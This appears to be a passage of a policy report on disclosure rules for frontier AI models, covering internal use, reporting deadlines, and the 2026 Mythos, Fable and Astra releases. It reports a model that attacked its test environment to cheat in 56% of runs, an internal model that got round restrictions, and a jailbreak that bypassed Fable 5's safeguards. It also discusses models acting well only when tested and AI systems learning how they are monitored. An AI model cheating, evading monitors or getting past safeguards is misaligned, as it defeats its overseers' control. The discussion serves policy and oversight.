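A developer should also include the strongest arguments against its own conclusion and explain why it left out any recommended evidence. Without that explanation, a regulator cannot tell whether the company considered a test irrelevant or forgot it. Charnock's questions make it easier to compare companies, but the answers alone do not establish that a model is safe. Knowing that agents run unsupervised for six hours and that experts review 40% of their changes is useful only with an argument for why that is enough.

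One part of the proposed standard is too lenient. Delaney and colleagues would accept an internal model if it adds no meaningful risk compared with AI systems and other tools that are already publicly available. This focuses on the risk the model adds, but the baseline rises whenever any company releases something dangerous. Charnock and colleagues similarly worry that a developer could defend its internal governance by pointing to competitors with weaker governance. A report should therefore also state the total risk, as Anthropic's Risk Reports are meant to do.

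### One report for three sets of rules

Delaney and colleagues designed their report to satisfy California, New York and the EU Code at once. The two states have almost identical requirements. The EU's are less clear, because the AI Act does not specify whether its duties extend to internal use. The Code, however, defines "use" to include use by the company itself, and it requires the company to explain in a Model Report why the risks are acceptable, an argument close to a safety case. A company could write this argument once and send each authority the parts it needs. But the Model Report is due by the day of release, so the state summaries are the only regular reports of these that would cover a model the company never releases.

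The paper acknowledges that its recommendations go beyond the legal minimum in several respects. This limits what a shared format can achieve, since a company that sends California one paragraph may still comply with the law. The format would be most useful if officials adopted it as a template, which New York has more power to do than California.

Delaney and colleagues would put information about employees in a separate confidential annex. A description of how a company vets staff and watches for theft would help a malicious insider avoid detection. They also advise companies to consider whether a misbehaving AI system might obtain a report and learn how it is being monitored. That risk is a good reason to keep details of monitoring out of public reports, but not to keep the whole report secret.

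Charnock and colleagues suggest a high-level public report alongside detailed private ones. A company could produce the public report with little extra work by redacting the quarterly summaries it already has to write. That would restore much of what the California legislature removed in 2025, though only for companies that volunteered.

### When to file an update

Both groups combine regular deadlines with reports triggered by changes. Charnock and colleagues propose a report whenever a company significantly changes how it uses internal models, or every 90 days, whichever is sooner. Benchmark scores, which are expensive to produce, would be due after a major update to an internal model or every 90 days, again whichever is sooner. They prefer a standalone report to a section in a system card, because a card explains how internal models contributed to one product and can leave out their other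 uses.

Delaney and colleagues define the change more precisely. A developer must file an update within 14 days if the means, motive or opportunity for harm has increased since its last report. The update must be comprehensive if the change significantly undermines the safety case, but a smaller problem needs only a targeted update. A serious and unforeseen incident should also prompt a new safety case. If none of this happens for three months, the developer files a routine report, which may largely repeat the last one.

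For example, a company files a report on 1 February and gives staff a much more capable model on 20 March. It would next report on 2 May under the 90-day rule alone, but the 14-day rule would require a report by 3 April. The two-week deadline would fall before release even for a model used internally for only three weeks.

The drawback is that a deadline follows soon after internal use starts, which is close to what critics of release triggers wanted to avoid. Charnock and colleagues concede that significant changes may be frequent and that companies may rush their reports or misreport. Delaney and colleagues reduce the burden by letting companies reuse recent tests that are still valid and by matching the length of a report to the size of the change. Unlike a release-day report, theirs would not delay a product. The 14-day rule is justified for large jumps in capability or access, and the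 quarterly report can cover smaller changes.

The company still decides whether its own safety case has failed. The quarterly report partly protects against a wrong decision, which matters because many small changes to tools, training and permissions can add up to a much riskier system. Charnock and colleagues say companies should also report any new privileged use of AI, even if they believe the old safety case covers it, so that a regulator could disagree.

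### Checking the answers

Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders cannot easily verify a report about systems they have never seen, but think developers have only weak incentives to mislead because the published framework and later reports create a written record that could be held against them. This seems optimistic. The record can be held against a developer only if contrary evidence comes out, and nearly all the evidence about an internal model is inside the company. Americans for Responsible Innovation makes a similar complaint about SB 53 as a whole, and the complaint is stronger for summaries that journalists cannot read.

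Voluntary arrangements show that outside checks are feasible. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In May 2026, METR published a risk report for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models. Charnock and colleagues call the report the first assessment of internal-use risk across several companies. But each company could refuse to take part next time. A legal duty to let a qualified evaluator check one quarterly report a year would make such access more dependable, without requiring the state to employ its own team of testers.

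### How AI helps to build AI

In October 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that firms disclose how they use AI to develop new models, to give Washington a closer view of this work. DiMolfetta reports that the proposal comes as a federal task force under Jay Clayton is shaping the government's relationship with developers. These disclosures would cover a different subject from California's summaries. A company could truthfully tell the Office of Emergency Services that it had found no catastrophic risk without mentioning that AI agents now did half of its research.

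A reporting duty needs more exact measures than "how AI is used." Delaney and colleagues list several, including the share of software tasks in the company's own code that a model can complete, the compute spent on experiments designed by AI compared with those designed by people, and the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. The last measures the result rather than the amount of AI involved, which is useful because a company might use thousands of agents and gain little, or use a few and double its rate of progress.

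Charnock and colleagues recommend publishing rounded or normalised figures and giving exact ones to regulators or to evaluators bound by confidentiality, because publishing exact figures could spur rivals to speed up their own automated research. A federal rule could do the same, and officials would lose little.

These figures would also help officials decide how often developers should file every other internal report. Quarterly reports are frequent enough only if models do not change too much in three months, and automated research is the most likely reason they would. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues urge California to prepare for fully automated AI research, but the state's summaries do not have to show how close a company is to it. If a developer reported that it now made six months of progress in two months, officials would have grounds to ask for monthly reports.

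## Claude Mythos, GPT-6 Astra and access before general release

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each built a model so good at hacking that they restricted access to its most dangerous abilities. Each company gave its model to staff first and then to selected outsiders, and published information during the process. The companies dated most of these steps, so readers can compare who could use a model on a given day with what the public knew about it at the time. That June, the US government announced a voluntary scheme for seeing models early, and ten days later it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of two models.

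### Anthropic's Mythos models

While training Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic saw signs that the model would be unusually capable. It worried that the model might damage the company's own systems, so it held a 24-hour alignment review (a check of whether the model behaves as its developer intends) before letting staff use an early version widely. This was the company's first such review, according to its *System Card* (2026) for the model. Staff got access on 24 February.

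Tests then showed that the model could by itself find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic decided not to make it generally available and instead offered it through Project Glasswing to organisations that maintain important software, on condition that they use it only for cybersecurity.

| Date in 2026 | Who had access | What Anthropic published |
| --- | --- | --- |
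| 24 February | Anthropic's staff | No announcement |
| 26 March | Anthropic's staff | A draft blog post, by accident |
| 7 April | About 50 companies and institutions | A system card, an update on alignment risk and a technical post on cyber abilities |
| 9 June | Anyone (Fable 5); Glasswing partners (Mythos 5) | A launch post and one system card for both |
| 12 June | No customers | A statement on the government's order |
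| 26 June | Some US organisations, newly approved for Mythos 5 | Small corrections to the card, a day earlier |
| 1 July | Users worldwide (Fable 5) | An account of the suspension, a day earlier |
| 1 September | General users (Fable 5.1), with Mythos 5.1 released alongside | One system card for both |

Some outside testers, including government bodies, also had Mythos Preview before April. DataLearnerAI's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card深度解读* (2026), a Chinese commentary, gives the number of partners and reports the leak, citing *Fortune*. Anthropic had mistakenly left the draft in storage that anyone could open. The public learned of the model through the leak, 30 days after staff began using it widely, and got a proper account after 42 days.

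Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, with its 30-day rule for riskier internal models, took effect on the day staff got Mythos Preview. If Anthropic had determined that day that the model posed significantly greater risks, its analysis would have been due on 26 March, 12 days before the card appeared. But the 30 days run from the determination, not first use, so the dates alone do not show a breach.

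The February Risk Report is harder to judge. The most capable model it discussed was Claude Opus 4.6, although Anthropic already had reason to expect a much stronger one. The policy requires a Risk Report to cover an internal model only if the company thinks it could add significant risk. In April Anthropic rated the risk from misaligned models as very low, but higher than for earlier models. That makes the omission defensible, but anyone who read the February report to learn how dangerous Anthropic's models were got an answer that was already out of date or soon would be. One sentence saying that a stronger model would soon be in internal use would have fixed this, but it would also have tipped off competitors.

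Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos in April, on the day its partners got access. California's law requires a transparency report at that point for a model above its compute threshold. A rule tied to general release would not have required disclosure until 9 June, 63 days later, when Anthropic first sold a model of this class to the general public. The card is more than 240 pages long, far beyond the legal minimum, and was the first Anthropic had written for a model it did not put on general sale.

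Anthropic states in a footnote that its policy did not require it to withhold Mythos Preview, so it could have released the model to everyone in April. It therefore made the most important safety decision in the sequence outside the policy meant to govern such decisions. Anthropic had concluded that catastrophic risks remained low, though it was less confident about one of them, the automation of AI research, than it had been for any previous model.

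### One model under two names

On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for the Glasswing partners. The two models have the same weights, but Fable 5 also has classifiers, separate AI systems that screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. When a classifier triggers in Anthropic's apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user gets a notice. In Anthropic's early data, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. In the rest, Fable 5 performs about as well as Mythos 5.

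Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the pair as "two configurations" of one model. A third was to follow soon for selected biology researchers, with the biology and chemistry safeguards lifted and the cyber safeguards left on. Anthropic has used the names inconsistently. Its launch post called the third configuration Fable 5 in one place and Mythos 5 in another, and two days after publishing the card, the company had to correct "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections.

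Whether this is one product or several affects how many reports a developer must produce. One argument for treating it as one product is that the configurations share the same weights, so a thief who stole the weights of either would get the same model. Anthropic concedes that a determined, well-resourced state would have a significant chance of accessing the model's unprotected biological abilities, for example by theft. Results from tests of general ability and alignment also largely carry over from one configuration to the other. The difference between the two also depends on the safeguards holding. A universal jailbreak, which gets past a model's safeguards across a wide range of tasks, would turn Fable 5 into something close to Mythos 5. An outside bug bounty found none in over 1,000 hours, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test.

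The argument for treating Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as separate products is that users can do different things with them. Mythos 5 scores far higher than Opus 4.8 on cyber tests, while Fable 5, with its classifiers on, scores about the same as Opus 4.8. The audiences also differ. Because Fable 5 was open to everyone, Anthropic had to add two kinds of harm to its risk analysis. The model might undermine research at other AI developers or decisions inside major governments. Neither had applied to Mythos Preview, which only a few partners could use.

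Under the EU Code, Fable 5 seems to qualify as "similarly safe or safer" than Mythos 5 for cyberattacks, because it has the same abilities and more safeguards, but it probably doesn't qualify for loss of control. The Code allows the comparison only if the developer foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, and Anthropic had just named two. Even a model with stronger safeguards can carry new risks because more people rely on it.

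Developers should file one report for each set of weights, with a separate account of the safeguards and users for each configuration. Anthropic's card comes close to this, since it covers both models and identifies which one each test used. Requiring a new report for every configuration would be wasteful, because developers adjust filters for individual customers all the time. But if the law required reports only for new weights, a developer could report once and then lift a safeguard for ten thousand more customers without telling anyone. Developers should therefore have to update the report when a new configuration drops a safeguard that the last report relied on, or when a lightly protected configuration reaches a much larger group.

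Such updates can be quick. The card also covers a safeguard against using Fable 5 to develop competing frontier models. Anthropic changed how the safeguard worked within two days of launch. It revised the card on 11 June, listed the changes at the front and kept its discussion of the earlier version where that was still relevant.

By September the arrangement had become routine. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, describes them as two forms of one model with different levels of safeguards, "as with previous models in this class".

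### OpenAI's warning about Astra

The public first heard of Astra on Sunday 2 August, when OpenAI announced in a blog post that the unreleased model had solved ten long-standing mathematics problems at a cost of about $2,000 each, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess ‘critical’ hacking capabilities* (2026). OpenAI warned about the model's cyber abilities five days later.

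| Date in 2026 | Who had access | What OpenAI published |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 August | OpenAI | Proofs of ten mathematical results |
| 7 August | OpenAI, with some internal work paused | A warning that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities |
| 18 August | OpenAI, under stricter controls | A post on pacing development and strengthening safeguards |
| 1 September | OpenAI | Confirmation of the Critical level, with some test results |
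| 3 September (launch) | Planned: general users, and a small group of testers for advanced cyber work | Planned: a system card |

There is no sign that OpenAI held the warning back, although the good news came first. In its post of 7 August, OpenAI said that the worrying results were a few days old and that it had reached its conclusion a few hours earlier. It also announced that government agencies and selected safety organisations would test the model.

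Under OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on protected targets when given only a general goal. On 7 August OpenAI had not finished testing for this, and it published no scores, so readers could not check its conclusion.

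The evidence came 25 days later. Astra got a perfect score on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra far outscored its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on that test too. In separate work with experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks. OpenAI concluded that the model was Critical.

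OpenAI also published early results on its safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with attacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, the models were given very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the systems around them. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs and Astra in none. These are large improvements, but OpenAI was testing its own model. Because Astra's training does not make it refuse every harmful request, OpenAI also uses classifiers and monitoring.

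Anthropic kept quiet for six weeks and then published nearly everything at once, while OpenAI warned the public almost immediately and published the evidence later. OpenAI's approach is better for someone who defends a hospital's network, because 27 days' notice before launch is enough time to bring forward some repairs. It is less useful for someone who wants to check whether the launch is safe. OpenAI published its first test results two days before the launch, in a post where it also stated that the safeguards were good enough and left the details for the system card. OpenAI also does not give a date in either post for when its staff began using Astra, so nobody outside the company can calculate how long the internal period lasted.

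OpenAI planned to open the most advanced cyber functions first to a small group of testers and then to defenders through the Daybreak Blue programme. As with Fable and Mythos, the public would get the same model with more restrictions, though OpenAI kept a single name for it.

### When a model is never released

In September OpenAI reportedly shelved plans to release a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal safety tests. OpenAI had to disclose almost nothing publicly about the model, because neither California's law nor the company's own framework requires a public report on a model it does not deploy. California's confidential quarterly summary would cover the model only if OpenAI had assessed the catastrophic risk of using it internally.

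There is a reasonable argument against requiring a company to disclose a problem that led it to cancel a launch. Finding the problem and cancelling is what safety advocates want the company to do. If it then has to publish the failure, while a less careful competitor skips the test and launches, the rule penalizes the more careful company. A detailed account might also help people attack similar models or reveal what the company is researching.

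A model still exists after a company cancels its release. Staff may go on using it, and its weights are still worth stealing. If the model has a fault, another model the company already sells may have a milder form of it if the two were trained in much the same way. Other developers may be about to repeat the mistake. Customers and investors also have an interest in knowing whether a company dropped a model because it was unsafe or unprofitable, and the company has an incentive to be vague.

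There are precedents for more openness, all of them voluntary. Anthropic wrote a full card for Mythos Preview, OpenAI gave its August warning before it had settled whether Astra was Critical, and in July it published an account of how another internal model had got round restrictions. A duty could ask for much less than any of these. Within 30 days of abandoning a release for safety reasons, the developer would publish a short notice stating:

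- the general kind of failure
- whether staff still use the model, and under what limits
- whether the developer has found the same failure in any model on sale
- which authorities have the details

None of this requires test scores or a description of how the failure works. Deciding which models count is harder, because developers constantly abandon experiments. A planned release date is a poor test, since a company could avoid the duty by never setting one. Widespread use by staff would be a better test, because it would cover a model like Mythos Preview from 24 February and exclude the hundreds of versions that only a training team sees.

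### Thirty days with the government

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed the order that set up the federal scheme, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave three officials 60 days, until 1 August, to design the scheme with developers: the treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs electronic espionage, and of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks. Other officials advise them. The scheme has four steps:

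1. A developer asks whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The NSA's director decides, using a classified benchmark of advanced cyber abilities.
3. The developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government together choose which partners get early access.

An earlier draft set the period at 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware. The final version sets a maximum but no minimum, so a company that handed over a model two days before its partners got it would still satisfy the wording.

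The period comes before the release to partners, and so well before general release. For Mythos Preview, the full 30 days would have begun on 8 March, 12 days after Anthropic's staff got an early version. At that stage officials can still influence the choice of partners and safeguards, but they may be testing a different version from the one partners will receive. Because the benchmark covers only cyber abilities, a model that was poor at hacking but dangerous in biology would not be covered.

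Participation is voluntary, and the order prohibits using this part of it to create a licensing or approval requirement. Lawyers writing for Mondaq think it may be close to compulsory in practice, because a company that stays out could damage its reputation and attract the attention of national security officials. The scheme was still voluntary in late November, when Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, noted that Congress had passed none of the bills that would impose similar duties.

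The order makes the benchmark secret but does not require the rest of the framework to be. The White House later decided to keep the rest confidential too, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026). De Mooy, an AI policy consultant and critic of the scheme, also cites reports that the administration told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, to stop publishing its assessments of models.

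GPT-5.6 Sol went through an early, informal version of this process before the framework was finished. OpenAI first opened GPT-5.6 to a limited group for two weeks. De Mooy argues that the episode left the basic terms undefined: when the 30 days start, what justifies an extension, and what happens when time runs out. She puts the number of organisations with approved access at roughly 100 and notes that nobody has published the criteria for choosing them. She does not separate the government's part in the delay from OpenAI's own caution, which is difficult to do without published rules.

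### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, ten days after the order and three days after the launch, the government used a much stronger power and sent Anthropic an export control directive. It barred all foreign nationals, wherever they lived, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for every customer. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive gave no specific details of the security concern.

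Sources give different lengths for the suspension because they measure different periods. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and customers regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July, after 19. De Mooy's "nineteen-day shutdown" is therefore right for users. The headline of Bove (2026), *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, is imprecise, although two weeks does fit the US organisations that the government approved for Mythos 5 on 26 June, the fourteenth day.

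The cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and wrote code to demonstrate one of them. Anthropic says this was routine defensive work and that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. It adds that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

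Anthropic is not a neutral source, but its main claim, that other companies' models could reproduce the result, is easy to test. If it is correct, the suspension achieved little. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupts more harmless coding work. The government faced a hard decision on the first evening. It had a report of a bypass in a model that, without its safeguards, was the best in the world at hacking, and nobody could tell in an hour whether the bypass was narrow or general. The government could easily have defended a pause of a few days for testing, but not an eighteen-day suspension based on a letter that gave no reasons.

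More disclosure before launch would probably not have prevented any of this. Anthropic published its system card on launch day and says the government had helped attack Fable 5's safeguards in the preceding weeks. The new information came from a third party after release, and the United States had no procedure for handling it. Under the EU Code, such a finding can require an updated Model Report, and the AI Office can ask questions before restricting anything.

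Anthropic has since proposed part of such a procedure. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it is drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale measures how far a technique takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort an attack would still need, and how easily others could find the technique. The Amazon finding would score low on the first measure, if Anthropic's tests are right. A common scale would give officials something to cite in a letter. But measuring against existing tools has the same drawback as Delaney and colleagues' standard for internal models, because every dangerous release makes the next jailbreak seem less severe. Governments should also be wary of adopting a scale that only developers have written.

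The directive ended with conditions. According to 9to5Mac, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed an export licence after it had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, work with the government on protocols for future releases, and report malicious activity. Anthropic separately promised designated officials expanded early access to any model that materially advances abilities relevant to national security, and to that model's safeguards. These promises closely resemble the measures that the June order describes as voluntary, and other developers will have noticed how Anthropic came to make them. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls and advised developers to consider whether they need to check their users'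 nationality.

### How much of the review should be secret

The security case for keeping the tests secret is strong. OpenAI could not rely on Astra's perfect score because the questions were public. A classified benchmark avoids that problem while it stays classified. Publishing full results can also be dangerous. Astra found two previously unknown flaws during OpenAI's own testing, and OpenAI was still reporting them to the people who could fix them when it published its findings. A full public record of such a test would be a guide for attackers. Developers will also stop volunteering their models and trade secrets if they don't trust officials to protect them.

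None of this is a reason to keep the rules of the process secret. De Mooy accepts that reviewing such models before release is reasonable, and compares the scheme with older export controls. For decades the government published the encryption strengths and processor speeds that made a product subject to controls, but kept its assessment methods classified. Companies could therefore work out in advance whether the rules applied to them. She wants AI developers to have a public measure of compute or capability so they know when to expect a review, while the tests stay secret.

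A compute measure would miss gains from further training that uses little compute. A developer could apply a capability measure only after training, which is too late to give the advance warning De Mooy wants. Using compute as a first screen and repeating a few cyber tests after significant updates would cover most cases.

She also proposes that developers should be free to release a model when the review period expires, unless the government invokes a named legal power and gives its reasons. An understaffed agency might run out of time to review a dangerous model, but under a voluntary scheme the developer can already release it at any time. A written default would take no power away from the government, and it would make informal pressure harder to apply without leaving a record.

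The public needs less information than the developer. Publishing annual figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and how many models it restricted would not help attackers. Nor would publishing the criteria for joining the list of approved organisations, which can repair their software first. A small hospital supplier left off the list currently cannot find out why, or how to apply.

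The export control power should carry the stronger protections, because it is the one a company cannot decline. De Mooy calls for at least a written explanation with narrow redactions, a stated way to get the restriction lifted, and an appeal to another authority. Anthropic asked for something similar on the night of the directive. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only under a statute and on technical grounds that the company can see.

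## One year of model updates tested against the rules

Anthropic changed one of Fable 5's safeguards within two days of launch and added a new classifier within a month. Most disclosure rules suit a single launch better than a product that keeps changing. This section follows an invented company's updates over most of a year to show which changes the California, New York and EU rules clearly cover and which they leave to the company's judgement.

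### An invented year

The company earns several billion dollars a year, has signed the EU Code and has used 3 × 10^26 operations to train a model. Its staff start using the model on Monday 1 February 2027 (day 0), a month after the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect. Fifty firms, some of them in the EU, start paying for access on day 45, and everyone can use the model from day 60.

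On day 100 the company gives the model new tools and more computing power for each answer, without retraining it. On day 130 it releases a smaller, distilled version. On day 190 it releases a model from a new training run under the same product name, and on day 240 it cancels the planned release of a successor. The dates below ignore public holidays.

| Day | Event | California and New York | EU, under the Act and the Code | No clear answer |
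| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before 0 | Company plans the training run | Nothing | Notice to the Commission within two weeks of knowing the run will pass 10^25 operations | – |
| 0 (1 February) | Staff use begins | Confidential summary of any assessment of internal use: to New York by 30 April, to California on the company's own schedule | Lighter tests, with no report yet | Whether the company must file if it made no assessment |
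| 45 (18 March) | 50 paying firms | Public transparency report that day | Model Report to the AI Office that day, or by 8 April with an interim report | How to classify a free trial |
| 60 (2 April) | General release | Nothing, if the model is unchanged | Updated report, if wider use undermines the case for accepting the risks | Whether it does, and by when the update is due |
| 100 (12 May) | Tools and inference compute | Public report that day, if the change is "substantial" | If the change is "material", updated report finished before launch and sent within five business days of its approval | What the two adjectives mean |
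| 130 (11 June) | Distilled version | Public report that day, if it is a frontier model or a substantially modified version of one | Updated report or a new one | Whether it is a new model |
| 190 (10 August) | New model, old name | Public report that day | New Model Report that day, after an earlier notice to the Commission | Little, if the model comes from a new training run |
| 240 (29 September) | Successor shelved | Confidential summary of any assessment: to New York by 30 October, to California on the company's own schedule | Early notice already given, no Model Report for a new model | Whether reports on models still on sale must mention it |

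The company clearly has to publish a transparency report on days 45 and 190. Whether it publishes two more, on days 100 and 130, depends largely on its own definition of "substantially modified". The AI Office could receive two to six Model Reports and updates about the same events.

The EU process starts earliest. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose models expect developers to estimate a model's training compute before the main run begins, because they must already have reserved the chips by then. A developer whose estimate falls below the threshold must keep monitoring compute throughout the model's life, in case later training pushes the total over. In the example, the Commission would know the model existed before any employee had used it, whereas New York might first receive a summary of the assessment of its internal use 28 days after general release. The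 New York State Senate's text lets the state's office share that summary with other government bodies.

General release gets the most public attention but triggers the fewest duties. State law already treated the model as deployed on day 45. In the EU, the Code lists limiting access to vetted users as a safety measure. If the company relied on that measure in its first Model Report, opening the model to everyone removes part of the justification in that report. But the Code's strict deadline, which requires the company to finish updating the report before launch, applies to "a deliberate change to a model", and admitting more users arguably isn't one. A careful company would avoid the problem by assessing both limited and general release in its first report.

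The 15-day delay makes this worse, because a company that used all of it would send the AI Office its full report on 8 April, six days after the public got the model.

On day 100 the EU text is the clearer of the two, since Samwald and colleagues name added tools and inference compute as examples of a material change. Most tests need about 20 business days, so the company would have to settle the upgrade's design and start testing by 14 April. The Code also requires it to test a model with the tools it is planning or considering, so if it had these tools in mind in March, it should already have some of the results and less testing left to do.

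Under the state laws, the company consults its own framework to decide whether the upgrade counts as substantial, and it might be tempted to narrow its definition of "substantially modified" shortly beforehand. It must publish and justify that change only if the change is a "material modification" of the framework, and DLA Piper (2025) points out that California's law does not define that term either. The company therefore decides both whether the upgrade is substantial and whether a change to its definition is material.

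It is unclear whether the distilled version counts as a new model in the EU. The Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after its main training run as part of the same model's life, and gives distillation, compression to lower numerical precision and merging of weights as reasons for this broad view. On that reading, the company updates its existing report. But if the company trained the smaller model from scratch on the larger one's answers, there was a second training run, and the smaller model could equally be a new one. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. In the United States, the company could argue that a small model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations is neither a frontier model nor a version of one.

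Under the broad view, the shelved successor is a version of a model already on sale if the company built it by training the existing model further. Model Reports must describe versions in use as well as those on the market, and under the Code, a developer's own use counts. So if staff kept using the successor, the next update should describe it. If it came from a new training run, the company could leave it out unless the reason for shelving it also cast doubt on a model customers were using.

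### Release dates and reporting intervals

Anthropic's real schedule was at least as busy. Its most capable model at the start of the period was Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Anthropic then announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, Mythos 5 on 9 June and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, with Fable versions alongside the last two. Two of these launches fell in the quarter starting 7 April, and three in the six months from that date. Including Opus 4.6, there were at least four in the year, not counting the less capable models Anthropic released in the same period.

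Mythos Preview was Anthropic's newest model of this class for 63 days and Mythos 5 for 84. If a company reports at fixed intervals and launches on a random day, the chance that a report date falls while such a model is still the newest is the model's time at the top divided by the interval:

| Time as the newest model | Report every 3 months | Every 6 months | Every year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
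| 63 days | 69% | 35% | 17% |
| 84 days | 92% | 46% | 23% |

A six-monthly report would therefore miss most models like these. An annual review, such as the audit in Illinois, would usually cover a model that the company had already replaced.

The comparison exposes a weakness in the Code's six-month refresh, although three launches by one company are a small sample and Mythos Preview never went on general sale. In the invented example, the first refresh is due on 18 September, day 229, but the company replaces the model 39 days earlier, on day 190. If the company had judged the new tools too minor for an update, it would not have had to report on them until the refresh. Customers would then have used the upgraded model for 90 days before its replacement without the AI Office receiving a report on it. A replaced model can stay available for months, however, so a later report may still cover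 it.

Another deadline in the Code has the same fault. If a safe reference model turns out not to be safe, a company that relied on it for lighter duties has six months to find another or complete the assessment it skipped. At Anthropic's 2026 pace, the company might have launched two more models by then.

### Names and routers

The rules apply to models, not products, so on day 190 the company in the example has to publish a report for its new frontier model even though the product keeps its old name. The unchanged name makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the company has complied. A journalist who finds a transparency report dated 18 March under the product's name would see no sign that a second one was due.

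Even when developers do not reuse names, outsiders struggle to match results to models. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 100,000 test results for 5,816 models and found the same model listed as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4". Its software maps such variants to one identifier, but it can't separate two models with the same name unless the developer reveals that there are two.

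Outsiders also cannot easily infer a silent change from test scores. In 98.2% of cases, only one party had reported results for a given model on a given test, so there was nothing to compare them with. When several organisations had reported comparable results, their figures differed by more than 5% about half the time. A sudden change in score might reflect a new model or only different test settings, which most reports did not fully specify.

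Some products also use a router, software that chooses which of several models answers a request. In a simple example, Fable 5 hands risky requests to Opus 4.8, and Anthropic rightly tells the user about it. Without such a notice, a user cannot know which system card describes the model that answered.

Suppose a product sends 10% of requests to a powerful model and the rest to a cheap one, and the developer raises the powerful model's share to 60%. Neither model has changed, and both already have transparency reports, so state law probably requires nothing. The EU Code could require an update, because a model's use or its place in a larger system may have changed materially, and signatories recognise that they should consider the surrounding software when they assess risk.

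If customers can also select the powerful model directly, an attacker gains little from a change to the router. If the router is a safeguard, as in Fable 5, a small adjustment could give millions of people access to abilities they didn't have the day before. Developers should therefore report changes to safeguard routers as they report changes to filters, but can leave out routine cost-saving adjustments.

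### Testing one version and releasing another

A developer saves copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. Thorough tests take weeks, so a developer short of time tests one checkpoint while it trains the next. In the example, outsiders first get access on day 45, so 20 business days of testing before then would have to start on day 17. If training continued until day 44, the main tests would miss the released model's last 27 days of training.

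Those extra weeks might only have corrected the model's tone, or they might have taught it to use a computer or made it less likely to refuse dangerous requests. California and New York require a summary of risk assessments, but the developer doesn't have to say which checkpoint produced each result. Google's May 2025 model card gave hacking scores for the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro although a newer version already existed, and readers could see this only because Google had labelled the versions by date.

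The EU Code is stricter because signatories must report scores across versions of a model. They can reuse earlier results only if those are "still appropriate". This leaves some latitude, but a company that reused month-old results after heavy further training would have to defend that decision to the AI Office.

The most thorough remedy is to stop changing the model until the tests are finished. A four-week freeze would take up 44% of a 63-day interval between launches, or a third of an 84-day one. Developers could work on the next model during the freeze, so the main drawback would be delaying the launch and any improvements for customers. A less restrictive rule would let training continue but require the developer to rerun its automated tests on the final version, name both checkpoints in the report and describe the training in between. If the automated scores changed by more than a stated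 margin, the developer would have to restart the longer tests. This would catch most large changes, though automated tests are poor at detecting a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test.

### Gains without more training

Compute thresholds have a problem apart from any dispute over modifications. California's cumulative total excludes the computing power a model uses to answer questions, according to AGORA's copy of the law. A developer could let a model work on each hard problem for ten minutes instead of ten seconds without changing the legal total.

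The company's definition of "substantially modified" can fill this gap only for a model already above the threshold. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations falls below it and is not a frontier model in California or New York, however capable it becomes with more time and better tools. The EU presumes systemic risk from training compute too, but the Commission can also designate a model, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel, if its abilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. Designation takes time and depends on somebody noticing, but it is better than having no way to include the model.

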